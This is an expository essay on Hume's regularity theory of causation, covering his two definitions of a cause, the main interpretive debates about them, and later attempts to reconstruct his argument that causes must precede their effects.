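# Hume's regularity theory of causation and the role of temporal priority in causal inference

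## Hume's question and the ideas needed to follow it

The regularity theory of causation holds that causation consists in patterns among events. One event causes another because events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first, and no hidden power or necessity ties the two together. The theory goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who set out his account in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and recast it in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume also held that a cause comes before its effect, a condition called temporal priority. Economists, epidemiologists and statisticians all use the order of events when they try to tell causes from effects, but it is less clear why the order should help. Coming first may be part of what it is to be a cause, it may only be good evidence of being one, or it may follow from some deeper difference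 between causes and effects.

Hume's standard example is a collision between billiard balls. *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, a pamphlet he wrote in 1740 to explain the *Treatise* to more readers, describes one ball rolling quickly towards another at rest. They strike, and the resting ball starts to move. Hume thought this as perfect a case of cause and effect as anyone could find, and he asked what a careful observer finds in it. The balls touch before the second one moves, with no pause between the shock and the motion. The first ball's motion comes before the second ball's motion. The same thing happens each time the observer tries other balls of the same sort. Beyond that, Hume reports, "I can find nothing farther." Nobody sees the first ball make the second one move.

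Hume argues that reason alone cannot tell us that the second ball will move. He imagines Adam, newly created with full powers of reasoning but no experience, watching the first ball approach. Adam cannot tell what will happen. If he could deduce the motion from the impact, any other outcome would involve a contradiction, but he can conceive of the second ball staying where it is without contradiction. In the part of the *Enquiry* that begins with *Of the Origin of Ideas*, Hume explains why the motion still seems obvious to us. People have seen collisions since infancy, and their habit of expecting the result is so strong that they forget they ever learned it. The need for experience is easier to see in less familiar cases. Two smooth slabs of marble laid face to face take great force to pull straight apart but very little to slide, and a person who had never handled such slabs would not guess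 this.

Hume cared about causation because he thought so much else depended on it. In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, the section of the *Treatise* where his analysis begins, he considers the three relations that comparing ideas cannot settle: identity over time, position in space and time, and causation. He argues that only causation can by itself take a person beyond what the senses present, and that the other two need its help. Someone who returns to a room and takes the desk there to be the same desk as yesterday is assuming that nothing caused it to be swapped for another.

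In the *Enquiry*, Hume describes a man who believes his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him, and a traveller who finds a watch on a desert island and concludes that people were once there. Both reason backwards in time, from effect to cause, whereas a billiard player who expects the second ball to move reasons forwards, from cause to effect. So the fact that we can infer B from A does not tell us which of them is the cause. Hume held that all belief about history and all science outside geometry and arithmetic depends on inferences like these.

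### The copy rule

Hume used a general rule about ideas, which commentators call the Copy Principle, to find out what the idea of a cause contains. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of the *Treatise*, he divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as a person first has them, and ideas are the fainter images of these that occur in thinking. Both can be simple or complex. Under the Copy Principle, every simple idea, on its first appearance, derives from a simple impression that it resembles. A person who has never tasted a pineapple, for example, cannot form a proper idea of its taste. Complex ideas don't have to copy an impression in this way, because the mind can assemble them. People who have seen gold and mountains can imagine a golden mountain, though nobody has seen one.

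Hume's argument for the rule is itself a piece of causal reasoning, which uses constant pairing to show that there is a connection and time order to show its direction. He first observes that simple impressions and simple ideas come in matching pairs, and that a match so constant cannot be chance, so one must depend on the other. To decide which, he looks at the order in which they first appear. The impression always comes first, and he calls this priority "an equal proof" that impressions cause ideas and not the reverse.

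Hume also points out that to give a child the idea of scarlet, one shows the child something scarlet; nobody tries to produce the sensation by first exciting the idea. And a person blind or deaf from birth lacks both the impressions of the missing sense and the corresponding ideas. Unlike the order of appearance, these observations concern what happens to the idea when somebody supplies the impression or something blocks it. They would count as evidence of which causes which even for a person with no record of which came first.

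Hume himself raises one exception. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue but one, and someone lays the shades before him from deepest to lightest, with a gap where the missing one belongs. Hume grants that the man could probably supply the idea of the missing shade from his own imagination, but calls the case too singular to overturn the rule. Even if he is right, the case shows that the rule is a generalisation from experience with at least one admitted counterexample. This limits what Hume can conclude when he applies the rule to suspicious words. In the *Abstract*, he treats a philosophical term with no impression behind it as meaningless. His evidence supports only the milder claim in the *Enquiry*, that failing to find an impression "will serve to confirm our suspicion" that the term is empty.

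Even in its milder version, the rule changes the question about causation from "What is causation?" to "Which impression does the idea of a cause come from?" The new question makes it much clearer how to proceed, since an inquirer can take a case, such as the two balls, and go through what the senses deliver. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, Hume compares this method to a new microscope for examining the smallest ideas.

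### What the search turns up

Hume looks first for some quality that all causes share, and gives up quickly. Anything that exists can be a cause or an effect, whatever its qualities, so the idea must come from a relation between things. He then names three components:

- **Contiguity**: a cause and its effect adjoin in space and time, either directly or through a chain of intermediate causes, as when a push at one end of a row of touching balls moves the ball at the other end.
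- **Temporal priority**: the cause comes before the effect, a condition that Hume knew to be controversial and defended with an argument he did not wholly trust.
- **Necessary connection**: the effect does not merely come after the cause but in some sense has to, and Hume thought this component far more important than the other two.

Contiguity is the component Hume was least committed to. In the *Treatise* he says that it is essential, or at least that he will suppose so for now. The online commentary *Overview of Treatise Book 1 Part 3, Sections 1-10* explains that Hume thought smells, tastes and feelings have no location. They can still be causes and effects, but something with no location cannot lie next to anything. He dropped the requirement in the *Enquiry*.

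The third component, necessary connection, is the hard one to explain. One thing can be next to another and earlier than it without causing it, so the first two components are not enough. But we observe no necessity in the collision. Defining a cause as what *produces* its effect is circular, since "produce" is only another word for "cause". Hume compares himself to someone who cannot find a lost thing where he expected it and starts searching the neighbouring fields. He sets the problem aside for eleven sections of the *Treatise* and asks instead how people come to infer effects from causes. That question leads him to constant conjunction, the pattern in which an event of one kind follows every event of another kind, and eventually to his two definitions of a cause. This change of approach also explains why the *Abstract*, written afterwards, lists constant conjunction third, where the *Treatise*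 at first has necessary connection.

### Terms from logic, probability and causal graphs

Later writers put Hume's claims, and the objections to them, in a vocabulary he did not have.

A **token** is a single dated event, and a **type** is a kind of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as a claim about types, and the claim that Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her cancer as one about tokens. Hume's theory needs both, because a particular collision happens only once and can be constantly conjoined with something only as a member of a type. Causal claims can also relate **variables**, which are quantities or features that may take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example that how much someone waters a plant influences how tall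 it grows.

A condition is **necessary** for an event if the event never occurs without it, and **sufficient** if the event always occurs when it holds. Oxygen is necessary for a candle to burn but not sufficient, because somebody still has to light the wick. Hume's "necessary connection" is closer to a strong kind of sufficiency, in which the cause could not have failed to bring the effect about. Despite the name, it does not mean that the cause is a necessary condition of the effect. Constant conjunction gives a much weaker kind of sufficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the standard reading, on which a cause is sufficient only in that events like it are, as a matter of fact, always followed by events like the effect.

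Many causal claims concern patterns with exceptions, and for these one needs probability. The **conditional probability** of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero.

Two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B); otherwise they are **correlated**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers about a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always together. To use invented numbers, suppose a ranger watches for 100 hours and sees the north geyser erupt in 10 of them, the south geyser in 10, and both in 9. The probability that the south geyser erupts in a given hour is 0.1, but given that the north one erupts, it is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. If the eruptions were independent, both geysers would erupt in about one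 hour out of 100, not nine.

Swapping the two geysers in that calculation changes nothing, because correlation is symmetrical, whereas causation usually is not. Correlation also differs from constant conjunction. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated, although many smokers never develop the disease. Conversely, eating carrots is constantly conjoined with eventual death, but the two are not correlated, because everyone who avoids carrots also dies.

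Presumably neither geyser sets off the other. They probably have a **common cause**, such as a shared underground source. A common cause is a factor that causes two others and so makes them vary together. Hume calls heat and light "collateral effects of fire" and notes that one may infer either from the other, but he did not treat such cases as a threat to his theory.

A **causal graph** is a drawing of such arrangements, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. The geysers make a fork:

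north geyser ← underground source → south geyser

The billiard table, with a third ball added, makes a chain:

first ball moves → second ball moves → third ball moves

"Directly" is relative to what is in the drawing. If we leave out the second ball, the arrow runs straight from the first to the third. The standard graphs contain no loops, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, causal modelling of this kind began in the 1920s with the American biologist Sewall Wright. Researchers still disagree about how to read the diagrams, and Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys several distinct meanings that people attach to them. The arrows do not show when events happen, so the claim that every arrow must run from an earlier event to a later one is an additional one that needs its own defence.

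### Three questions about causation

Discussions of Hume easily confuse two questions that have different answers. The first is what causation is, or what must be true of the two balls, beyond their both moving, for one motion to have caused the other. The second is how people find out that one thing caused another. A doctor can have excellent evidence that a drug works without having any opinion about whether causation is a regularity, a power or something else. Contiguity, order and repeated pairing might be good signs of causation even if they are not what causation is.

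The remaining question is what makes one of two causally related events the cause and the other the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) separates this question of direction from the question of what connects the events at all. For example, a theory might correctly imply that there is some causal link behind the geysers' joint eruptions without determining which events are causes and which are effects.

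Hume distinguishes cause from effect by time. His idea of causation includes the cause coming first, so if A causes B, then B does not cause A. But if causes precede their effects by definition, no cause can be simultaneous with its effect or later than it, whatever physicists discover. On this definition, a philosopher who tries to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation is also arguing in a circle. Another objection is that the definition only stipulates the difference between cause and effect without explaining it. Hume needs much less from temporal order in his argument for the copy rule. There, the order in which impressions and ideas appear is a reason to think that impressions cause ideas, and it could still be a reason even if the difference between cause and effect lay in something other than time.

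## Constant conjunction and Hume's two definitions of a cause

After failing to find necessity in a single collision, Hume asked how people come to infer effects from causes. He uses the example of flame and heat in *Of knowledge and probability*, the part of the *Treatise* that contains his account of causation. People remember feeling heat whenever they were near a flame. "Without any farther ceremony", he writes, they call the flame the cause and the heat the effect, and when they see another flame they expect heat. They are relying on constant conjunction, which no single case could have shown them.

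Hume admits that finding constant conjunction looks like very little progress. If we can see no necessity in one collision, we can see none in a hundred collisions just like it. But people start to infer one thing from another once they have seen enough cases, so he looks for what repetition adds.

Hume first considers whether reason takes people from past cases to the next one. Reason would need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this premise, because we can imagine the course of nature changing without contradicting ourselves. Experience cannot support it either, since every argument from experience already assumes it. Even if past flames had a power to heat, we would need the same premise to extend that power to the next flame. Hume concludes that people make the step out of habit, which he calls custom. Similarly, when someone hears a familiar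 word, its meaning comes to mind at once, without their recalling how people have used the word before.

Repetition changes the observer rather than the balls, since the collision someone sees today is independent of the one they saw a year ago and would have happened without it. Through this habit, the observer now feels a "determination of the mind" to pass from one object to its usual companion. Hume takes this feeling to be the missing impression from which the idea of necessity derives. He expected readers to resist this conclusion, and called it the most violent paradox in the *Treatise*.

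A person who decides to raise an arm seems to feel the power to raise it, and might instead get the idea of power from that feeling. In the *Enquiry*, Hume replies that the will moves the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver, and that we know this only from experience. If we felt the power, we would also know why it stops where it does. A man whose arm has just become paralysed feels as much in command of it when he tries to move it as a healthy person does. And according to anatomists, the will acts first on muscles and nerves, which most people know nothing about. These replies make it hard to believe that the feeling of effort reveals a tie between the decision and the movement, though they do not show that there is no such feeling.

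### The two definitions

Hume gives his two definitions together near the end of this argument. He first defines a cause as an object that precedes and adjoins another, where everything that resembles the first object precedes and adjoins something that resembles the second. He then defines it as an object that precedes and adjoins another and is united with it by habit. Thinking of the first object "determines the mind" to think of the second, and an impression of the first leads to a livelier idea of the second. "Object" here covers events as well as things.

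Hume says that his two definitions are two views of causation, which is both a "philosophical" relation and a "natural" one. Helen Beebee's *Hume's Two Definitions* (2011) gives examples of each. A philosophical relation is one by which a person can compare two things, as when someone wonders whether Paris is bigger than Rome. A natural relation leads the mind from one thing to another unprompted, as when the thought of stubbing a toe brings on the thought of pain.

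In the *Enquiry*, Hume shortened the definitions. One defines a cause as an object followed by another, where everything similar to the first object is followed by something similar to the second. The other defines it as an object that is followed by another and whose appearance "always conveys the thought to that other". He illustrates both with a vibrating string. When we say that the vibration causes the sound, we mean either that all similar vibrations have been followed by similar sounds, or that the mind anticipates the sound when it notices the vibration.

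Hume dropped contiguity from his later definition. His view that tastes and smells have no location cannot fully explain the change, because he already held that view in the *Treatise* and still included contiguity there. Marques, in *Sobre as duas definições de causa em David Hume* (2026), thinks gravity explains it better. Newton's law gives the attraction between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, with no term for anything between them, and its predictions were very accurate. If contiguity was only a well-supported hypothesis about causes, Hume could drop it when better evidence appeared. He kept the time order, replacing "precedent" with "followed by", which still puts the cause first.

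Hume also restated the first definition "in other words": "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." This is a different claim, because the definition covers only what happens when the first kind of object is present, not what would have happened without it. For example, a sprinkler may wet the lawn every time it runs, even if rain would have wetted the lawn anyway. Hume did not develop the clause, but later philosophers built a rival theory of causation on the same idea.

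The first definition in the *Treatise* is the usual source of the regularity theory. Let *c* and *e* be two token events, of types C and E. Then *c* causes *e* if and only if:

1. **Contiguity**: *c* and *e* adjoin in space and time, directly or through a chain. This excludes a curse that kills someone in another town with nothing passing between the two places.
2. **Temporal priority**: *c* comes before *e*. This excludes simultaneous and later causes, and it prevents any event from causing itself.
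3. **Constant conjunction**: an event of type E follows every event of type C, in the way that *e* follows *c*. This excludes coincidences, such as a phone that rings just after someone sneezes.

The clarity of the third condition depends on how clearly the types are defined. If C is "striking a match", the regularity fails, because wet matches do not light. If C is "striking a match exactly like this one in exactly these circumstances", it may have only one member, and then whatever follows it counts as constantly conjoined with it. Hume requires that the objects "resemble" one another but does not say how closely.

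Of the three conditions, only temporal priority distinguishes the cause from the effect. Contiguity is symmetrical, since if one ball touches another, the second also touches the first. Hume thought that constant conjunction also held in both directions, because he believed that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. The habit in his second definition works both ways too, since the mind passes from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects, as when someone sees smoke and thinks of fire. Without the word "precedent", his definitions would make smoke the cause of fire as much as fire the cause of smoke. Temporal priority therefore matters a great deal to his theory, although he told readers who doubted his argument for it that the affair was "of no great importance".

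### Cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose that inside a distant star one kind of reaction always follows another, and that nobody has ever observed either. The earlier reaction may well be a cause by Hume's first definition, but it is not one by his second, because no one has the habit of passing from the idea of one to the idea of the other.

An event can also meet the second definition without meeting the first. Suppose a man has eaten oysters only three times, always from the same polluted bay, and has fallen ill each time. The smell of oysters now makes him expect to be sick. Eating oysters therefore causes illness by the second definition, at least relative to his mind, but not by the first, since most people who eat oysters are fine.

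Beebee argues in *Hume's Two Definitions* that the definitions reflect two ways people arrive at causal judgements. The oyster eater arrives at his by association, and a researcher who goes through hospital records arrives at hers by comparing ideas. On her reading, the mismatch between the definitions is not a problem, because Hume did not mean each of them to state the exact conditions for being a cause. This takes seriously Hume's remark about philosophical and natural relations, which many commentators have found confusing. But it leaves open which judgement is correct when the oyster eater and the researcher disagree, a question on which Hume had firm views.

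The second definition also seems circular, because "determines" is a causal word. Marques points out that Hume changed it to "conveys" in the *Enquiry*, and takes the change as a sign that Hume was describing how a belief forms. But "conveys" is just as causal. Hume was content to apply his account to the mind as well. The impression of a flame is the cause, the lively idea of heat is the effect, and we know their connection, like any other, only from experiencing the two together. That is consistent, but someone who did not already know what a cause was could not learn it from the second definition.

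### Rules for judging causes

Right after the definitions, Hume sets out eight rules for deciding what causes what. He needs them because, on his account, nobody can rule out a cause by thought alone: "Any thing may produce any thing." The first three rules restate the three conditions, and Hume says it is chiefly constant union "that constitutes the relation".

Hume's fourth rule is that the same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect never arises except from the same cause. He says we learn this principle from experience. Once we have it, one clear experiment can be enough to identify a cause or effect, without the long repetition that first gave us the idea of a cause.

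Yeast makes dough rise, and so does baking soda mixed with something acidic. This looks like one effect with two causes, which would violate Hume's fourth rule. Under his fifth rule, we look for a quality that the different causes share, and here both fill the dough with carbon dioxide.

Hume's sixth rule concerns similar objects that have different effects. Two spoonfuls of yeast may look the same, but only one raises the dough. Since like causes have like effects, the spoonfuls must differ in some way that accounts for the result. Perhaps the baker mixed the one that failed with boiling water, which kills yeast.

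The seventh rule covers effects that grow or shrink with their causes. If more yeast makes the dough rise faster, the baker may treat the total effect as a sum of smaller effects, one for each part of the yeast. Hume warns against drawing this conclusion too broadly from a few trials, because more heat gives more pleasure only up to a point, after which it hurts. By the eighth rule, something that exists for a while in full working order without producing the effect cannot be its sole cause. Live yeast can sit in dry flour for weeks without making it rise, so the baker should look for something else the yeast needs, in this case water. Hume relies on the same principle when he argues that causes precede their effects.

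Hume thought such rules "very easy in their invention, but extremely difficult in their application". Every real case mixes many circumstances, and an investigator has to run new experiments to find out which were essential. In the bread example, the baker can vary the circumstances one at a time. Hume's rules also give her a reason to think that the yeast causes the rising and not the reverse, which is that the yeast went in first. She has a second reason that his rules don't include, which is that she put the yeast in herself.

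### Regularity, hidden powers or projection

The rules suggest that Hume thought causation was only regularity. His best statement of this view comes later in the *Treatise*, where he answers philosophers who found it inconceivable that matter in motion could cause thought. He replies that we find the two constantly conjoined, and that "the constant conjunction of objects constitutes the very essence of cause and effect." This holds even though his opponents have no habit of inferring one from the other. He argued the same way against philosophers such as Malebranche, who held that God moves the second billiard ball and that the impact is only the occasion for it. If the impact and the motion are constantly conjoined, Hume says, the impact is a real cause.

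Hume also made necessity an essential part of causation, but he called necessity "something, that exists in the mind, not in objects". That seems to put part of every cause in the mind of an observer. In *Hume as Regularity Theorist*, Millican (2024) quotes the eighteenth-century critic James Beattie, who asked whether, on this theory, fire has any power to melt lead. But Hume also insisted that the operations of nature do not depend on our thought. Two newer readings emerged in the 1980s and 1990s to resolve this conflict.

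On one reading, often called sceptical realism, Hume believed that nature contains real powers that we cannot understand. John Wright proposed this reading in 1983, and Edward Craig and Galen Strawson followed in 1987 and 1989. Strawson went through about sixty passages in which Hume seems to refer to such powers. One of the best is in the *Enquiry*, where Hume says that experience shows us one event following another "without instructing us in the secret connexion, which binds them together". In the *Treatise*, he also allows that objects may have qualities "with which we are utterly unacquainted", but he immediately adds that if we choose to call these qualities powers, it will be "of little consequence to the world". This remark is odd if Hume thought that causation really consists in such powers.

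Simon Blackburn proposed the other reading, projectivism, in 1990. On his view, someone who has seen a regular sequence comes to expect the second event when they meet the first, but has not discovered a new feature of the world. When they say that the first event causes the second, they express this readiness to infer. Blackburn compares this to a common account of Hume's ethics, on which moral judgements express feelings but can still be better or worse. Beebee defended a version of projectivism in a 2006 book. Projectivists' favourite text is Hume's remark that the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects". As Millican points out, though, Hume makes this remark to explain why readers will mistakenly resist his theory. Miller and Ghoroori (2024), in *Hume on causation*, object more generally that Blackburn's kind of projectivism conflicts with Hume's empiricist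 account of what gives ideas their content.

### Millican's case for the regularity reading

Millican favoured projectivism in 2007 but now thinks the original conflict was never real. His main evidence is that Hume, when discussing free will in the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry*, defines necessity in two ways to match his two definitions of a cause. Necessity consists either in the constant conjunction of like objects or in the mind's inference from one to the other. If constant conjunction is enough for necessity, necessity can be essential to causation and still exist in the world without an observer. Neither definition of necessity specifies which object comes first. In the *Treatise* they appear nearly 400 pages after the definitions of a cause, which may be why so many commentators missed them.

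Hume's use of these definitions counts against sceptical realism. He argues that human actions are as necessary as the motions of matter, because we find regular conjunctions between motives and actions and can infer one from the other. Opponents such as Samuel Clarke thought that matter has a further kind of necessity which actions lack. Hume answers that they can have no idea of such necessity. If he had believed in a hidden necessity in matter, Clarke could have replied that this was what he meant, and Hume's argument would have failed. Millican (2011), in *Hume, Causal Realism, and Free Will*, called this objection decisive, and it does look very hard to answer. He also responded to attempts to meet it by Wright, Peter Kail and Beebee (2007, *Humes Old and New II*).

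Millican also lists twenty passages in favour of the regularity reading and argues that scholars have neglected most of them. Apart from the two familiar definitions of a cause, there are eighteen. A well-known collection of essays on the dispute, published in 2000, quotes only four of these, once each, but quotes thirty-five times from the ten paragraphs of the *Treatise* where Hume puts necessity in the mind. The twenty passages are not equally strong, however. By Millican's own grouping, six treat experienced conjunction as evidence of causation, which a believer in hidden powers could accept. Another five mention the mind's inference alongside constant conjunction. That still leaves nine, drawn from both books, in which Hume defines causation or necessity by regularity alone.

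The ten paragraphs remain awkward for this reading. Millican regards them as overstatement by a young author in a hurry, and notes that Hume wrote nothing like them in the *Enquiry*, the work by which he later asked readers to judge him. Two sentences in the *Enquiry* still sound subjective. In one, Hume places necessity in a thinking being who considers an action, but he goes on to describe a spectator who knows every relevant circumstance, and what such a spectator could infer does not vary from one observer to another. So the reading fits the *Enquiry* well, but it fits the *Treatise* only if we discount some of Hume's most emphatic sentences. Millican also concedes that Hume never properly explains how he gets from a feeling in the mind to a definition in terms of regularity.

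Marques presents the most recent version of the main alternative. He defends Beebee's position against Paul Russell, who in 1984 took the first definition to describe causes among objects and the second to describe causes among our perceptions. On Marques's view, neither definition is an account of what causation is. He treats constant conjunction as a learned standard for judging causes, which people can revise, as Hume did when he dropped contiguity. This would explain why the rules rely so heavily on regularity without making Hume a regularity theorist.

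Part of Marques's case is that the regularity theory is mistaken. He says that the sequences we have observed may not be representative, and that an unknown third factor may produce a perfect correlation. The first point concerns our evidence, because Hume's first definition covers all similar objects, observed or not. The second is a serious objection to the theory, but it does not show that Hume rejected it. Strawson argued similarly that Hume was "too good a philosopher to hold such an implausible view". But good philosophers sometimes hold implausible views, and a reader who thinks Hume was only describing a standard of judgement still has to explain why he called constant conjunction the "very essence" of cause and effect.

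## Temporal priority and the problem of simultaneous causes

Constant conjunction can show that two kinds of thing are connected, but not which depends on which. Hume's argument for the copy principle therefore also needed the order in which impressions and ideas first appear. More pairings would not have settled the direction of dependence, because if impressions are constantly conjoined with ideas, then ideas are equally conjoined with impressions.

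Hume's definition of a cause requires it to precede its effect, so causes that occur at the same time as their effects would pose a problem for it. He reports the view of some philosophers that an object can produce another "in the very first moment of its existence". He answers that experience contradicts this "in most instances". Since "most" allows exceptions, he adds an argument meant to rule them all out.

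### The argument from delayed causes

The argument takes up one paragraph of the *Treatise*, and it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that at least one cause could be simultaneous with its effect.
2. It is an established maxim that if a thing exists for any time "in its full perfection" without producing an effect, it is not the sole cause of that effect. Something else must have set it off. A match that has lain in its box for a month, for example, cannot be the sole cause of a fire.
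3. So all causes must be simultaneous with their effects. A cause that held back for even a moment, when it could have acted, would not be a proper cause.
4. If a cause is simultaneous with its effect, and that effect with its own effect, and so on, then the whole chain happens at once. Nothing comes after anything else, and there is no time.
5. But we observe causes and effects following one another. So the supposition is false, and no cause could be simultaneous with its effect.

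Hume later made the maxim his eighth rule for judging causes. The mention of time in the fourth step depends on his view that time is only the succession of things. On this view, a world in which everything happened at once would have no time.

Few commentators have liked this argument. Palmer (2023), in *Hume on the Temporal Priority of Cause Over Effect*, quotes Barry Stroud, who called it "extremely puzzling", and Daniel Hausman, who said he did not understand it. Most of the trouble is in the third step, where Hume moves from one cause to all causes and from what could happen to what does happen. Neither move is valid in general. If one swimmer could cross the English Channel, it does not follow that all swimmers have crossed it.

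The maxim is also puzzling. If nothing that exists for any time before its effect can be the sole cause, then a complete cause apparently can never come first. The maxim alone would imply that causes are simultaneous with their effects, which is the opposite of what Hume wants. The absurdity in the fourth step would then count against the maxim, yet Hume never suggests that the maxim is in doubt.

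### Costa, Ryan and Palmer

In 1986, Michael Costa proposed a solution to the puzzle about the maxim. He read the maxim as forbidding only an interval between cause and effect. Hume believed that time consists of indivisible moments, each immediately followed by another. If a cause occurs at one moment and its effect at the next, no time passes in between, and the cause has not existed for any length of time without its effect. Costa also explains the move from "could" to "does". A cause that could act at once but acts later delays its effect, and the maxim rules out delay. But Palmer points out that Costa's version starts by supposing that causes in general could be simultaneous with their effects. Refuting that supposition leaves open that some could be.

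Ryan (2003), in *Hume's Argument for the Temporal Priority of Causes*, closes this gap with an extra premise. He takes a "sole cause" to be a sufficient cause, one that can bring about its effect without help, and reads the maxim as the claim that sufficient causes act as soon as possible. On this reading the maxim doesn't require simultaneity, since the earliest possible moment might be at once or the next moment. The extra premise is that if one sufficient cause could be simultaneous with its effect, all of them could. It would then follow from the maxim that all of them are. Ryan defends the premise by arguing that all causes have the same metaphysical standing, and that Thomas Hobbes, whom he considers Hume's main opponent, would have accepted it.

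Ryan also tries to show why succession would disappear if all sufficient causes were simultaneous with their effects. If an effect does not occur at some moment, part of its cause must be missing. That part could occur at the next moment only if its own complete cause occurred then too, along with the cause of that cause, and so on without end. Ryan thinks Hume would have found an endless chain of causes within a single moment absurd, so anything that does not occur now never will.

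Palmer replies that anything that happens now would need the same endless chain. Ryan's reasoning would therefore abolish causation altogether, whereas Hume claims only that succession would be abolished. This objection looks right. Palmer adds that Hume did not think endless causal chains absurd, citing the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, where Cleanthes sees no difficulty in one. This is weaker evidence, since Cleanthes means a chain in which each member comes after the one before.

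Palmer keeps Ryan's account of the third step but replaces the collapse with a simpler argument. If all causes were simultaneous with their effects, no cause would precede its effect. We observe causes preceding their effects, so not all causes are simultaneous with their effects, and by the third step none could be. Palmer also adds a premise, left out by Costa and Ryan, that no cause comes after its effect. Without it, Hume could conclude only that causes and effects occur at different times. Palmer does not argue for this premise, and philosophers who think backward causation is possible would reject it.

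Palmer's version of the argument is valid, but it needs us to observe *sufficient* causes coming before their effects. Palmer recognizes this and maintains that we do, but the billiard balls suggest that we don't. While the first ball is still rolling, somebody could pick it up and the second would not move, so the first ball's rolling is only part of a sufficient cause. By the time nothing can interfere, the balls are in contact and the first is already pushing the second. People who believe in simultaneous causes will say that the complete cause exists only then, and Palmer assumes in his premise that they are wrong.

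### Two strengths of impossibility

In *Modal Metaphysics and the Priority of Causes in Hume's Treatise*, Melamedoff (2024) gives Hume a better reason for generalizing from one cause to all. Ryan's claim that all causes have the same standing begs the question against philosophers such as the medieval theologian Bonaventure, who held that light acts instantly but machines do not.

Melamedoff relies instead on Hume's view that whatever we can imagine is possible. Hume thought that relations of place, time and causation can change while the related things stay the same. So if we can imagine two chairs five metres apart, we can imagine any two things five metres apart, provided they both have a location. Anger, for instance, cannot be five metres from a desk. But Hume thought that everything is in time and that anything can be a cause or an effect. So if we can imagine one cause simultaneous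 with its effect, we can imagine any two things related in that way. Ryan's extra premise therefore follows from principles Hume already accepted.

Melamedoff then raises a new objection to the fourth step. Even if every cause is simultaneous with its effect, it does not follow that everything exists at once. One group of causes and effects might occur now, and another group might begin a moment later without any cause. To rule this out, Melamedoff's reconstruction of Hume's argument needs the premise that whatever begins to exist has a cause.

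Hume believed this premise, but a few paragraphs later he argues that it is not absolutely necessary, because we can conceive of something starting to exist without a cause. For Hume, something is absolutely impossible if we cannot conceive of it, and naturally impossible if we can conceive of it but, given our experience of how things go together, cannot believe it. An uncaused beginning is impossible only in the natural sense. Hume's opponents deny that it is "absolutely necessary" for causes to come first, and Melamedoff concludes that Hume cannot refute them with a premise that is only naturally necessary.

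Melamedoff considers three ways to defend Hume, and none fully works. Hume might have been arguing from his opponents' assumptions, since most of them thought it absolutely necessary that everything has a cause. But his argument also relies on his own theory of time, which they had no reason to accept. He might instead have wanted to show only that simultaneous causes are naturally impossible, though this does not fit the way he introduces the argument. Finally, he might have known that the argument failed and hinted as much when he told unconvinced readers not to worry, but there is no strong evidence for this.

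A defender of Hume could also say that the premise about uncaused beginnings only has to be true, not necessary, because Ryan's version of the argument moves from what could happen to what does happen before it uses this premise. This seems logically correct, but the argument then depends on the maxim that causes act as soon as possible. If "possible" means "conceivable", Hume has no reason to believe the maxim, because we can easily conceive of causes acting sooner than they do, such as a fuse burning in half the time. Experience could at most support the claim that causes act as soon as nature allows. On that reading, the argument shows at most that simultaneous causes are naturally impossible, so Melamedoff's conclusion still holds, though for a different reason.

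### How much depends on the condition

Right after the argument, Hume asks any reader who finds it unsatisfactory to let him assume its conclusion anyway, as he had just done with contiguity, because the matter is "of no great importance". He is right for his immediate purpose, since his account of necessary connection works just as well if some causes are simultaneous with their effects. For example, people who always find a dent under a heavy ball will come to infer one from the other, whether or not the ball arrived first.

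But the remark is not true of Hume's definitions, which distinguish cause from effect only by temporal priority. He kept this condition in the *Enquiry* but left out the argument for it.

The claim that causes come before their effects can mean several things, and a case that refutes one of them may leave the others standing:

- **The cause begins earlier.** Someone starts to strike a match before the match starts to burn. Hume's argument is about this claim, since his opponents held that a thing can act in the first moment of its existence.
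- **The cause ends earlier.** It is over by the time the effect starts. This is a stronger claim and is often false. Hausman points out that a person may still be striking the match when it begins to light.
- **The cause adjoins its effect without a gap.** No time passes between them. A flash of lightning ends before a distant observer hears the thunder, and the travelling sound fills the time in between.

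### Kant's stove and cushion

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that time order matters to causation, but he thought that most causes in nature are simultaneous with their effects. In the *Second Analogy* of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he gives the example of a heated stove that warms a room on a cool day. The stove is hot while the room is warm. Kant argues that a cause must still exist when its effect first appears, because if it had ceased a moment before, the effect would never have come about. In his view, effects seem to come later only because a cause cannot produce its whole effect in an instant.

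A defender of the sequential view, on which causes always precede their effects, can reply that the stove was hot before the room was warm. Heat takes time to cross a room, so the warmth at any moment comes from heat the stove gave off a little earlier, and the room stays warm for a while after the fire goes out. Kant's example therefore shows that a cause need not end before its effect starts, but it does not show that the two can begin together.

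Kant's other example is a lead ball that makes a hollow in a cushion while resting on it. He thought we can still tell which is the cause, because what matters is "the order of time, not the lapse of time". If he lays the ball on a smooth cushion, a hollow follows, but if the cushion already has a hollow for some other reason, no lead ball follows.

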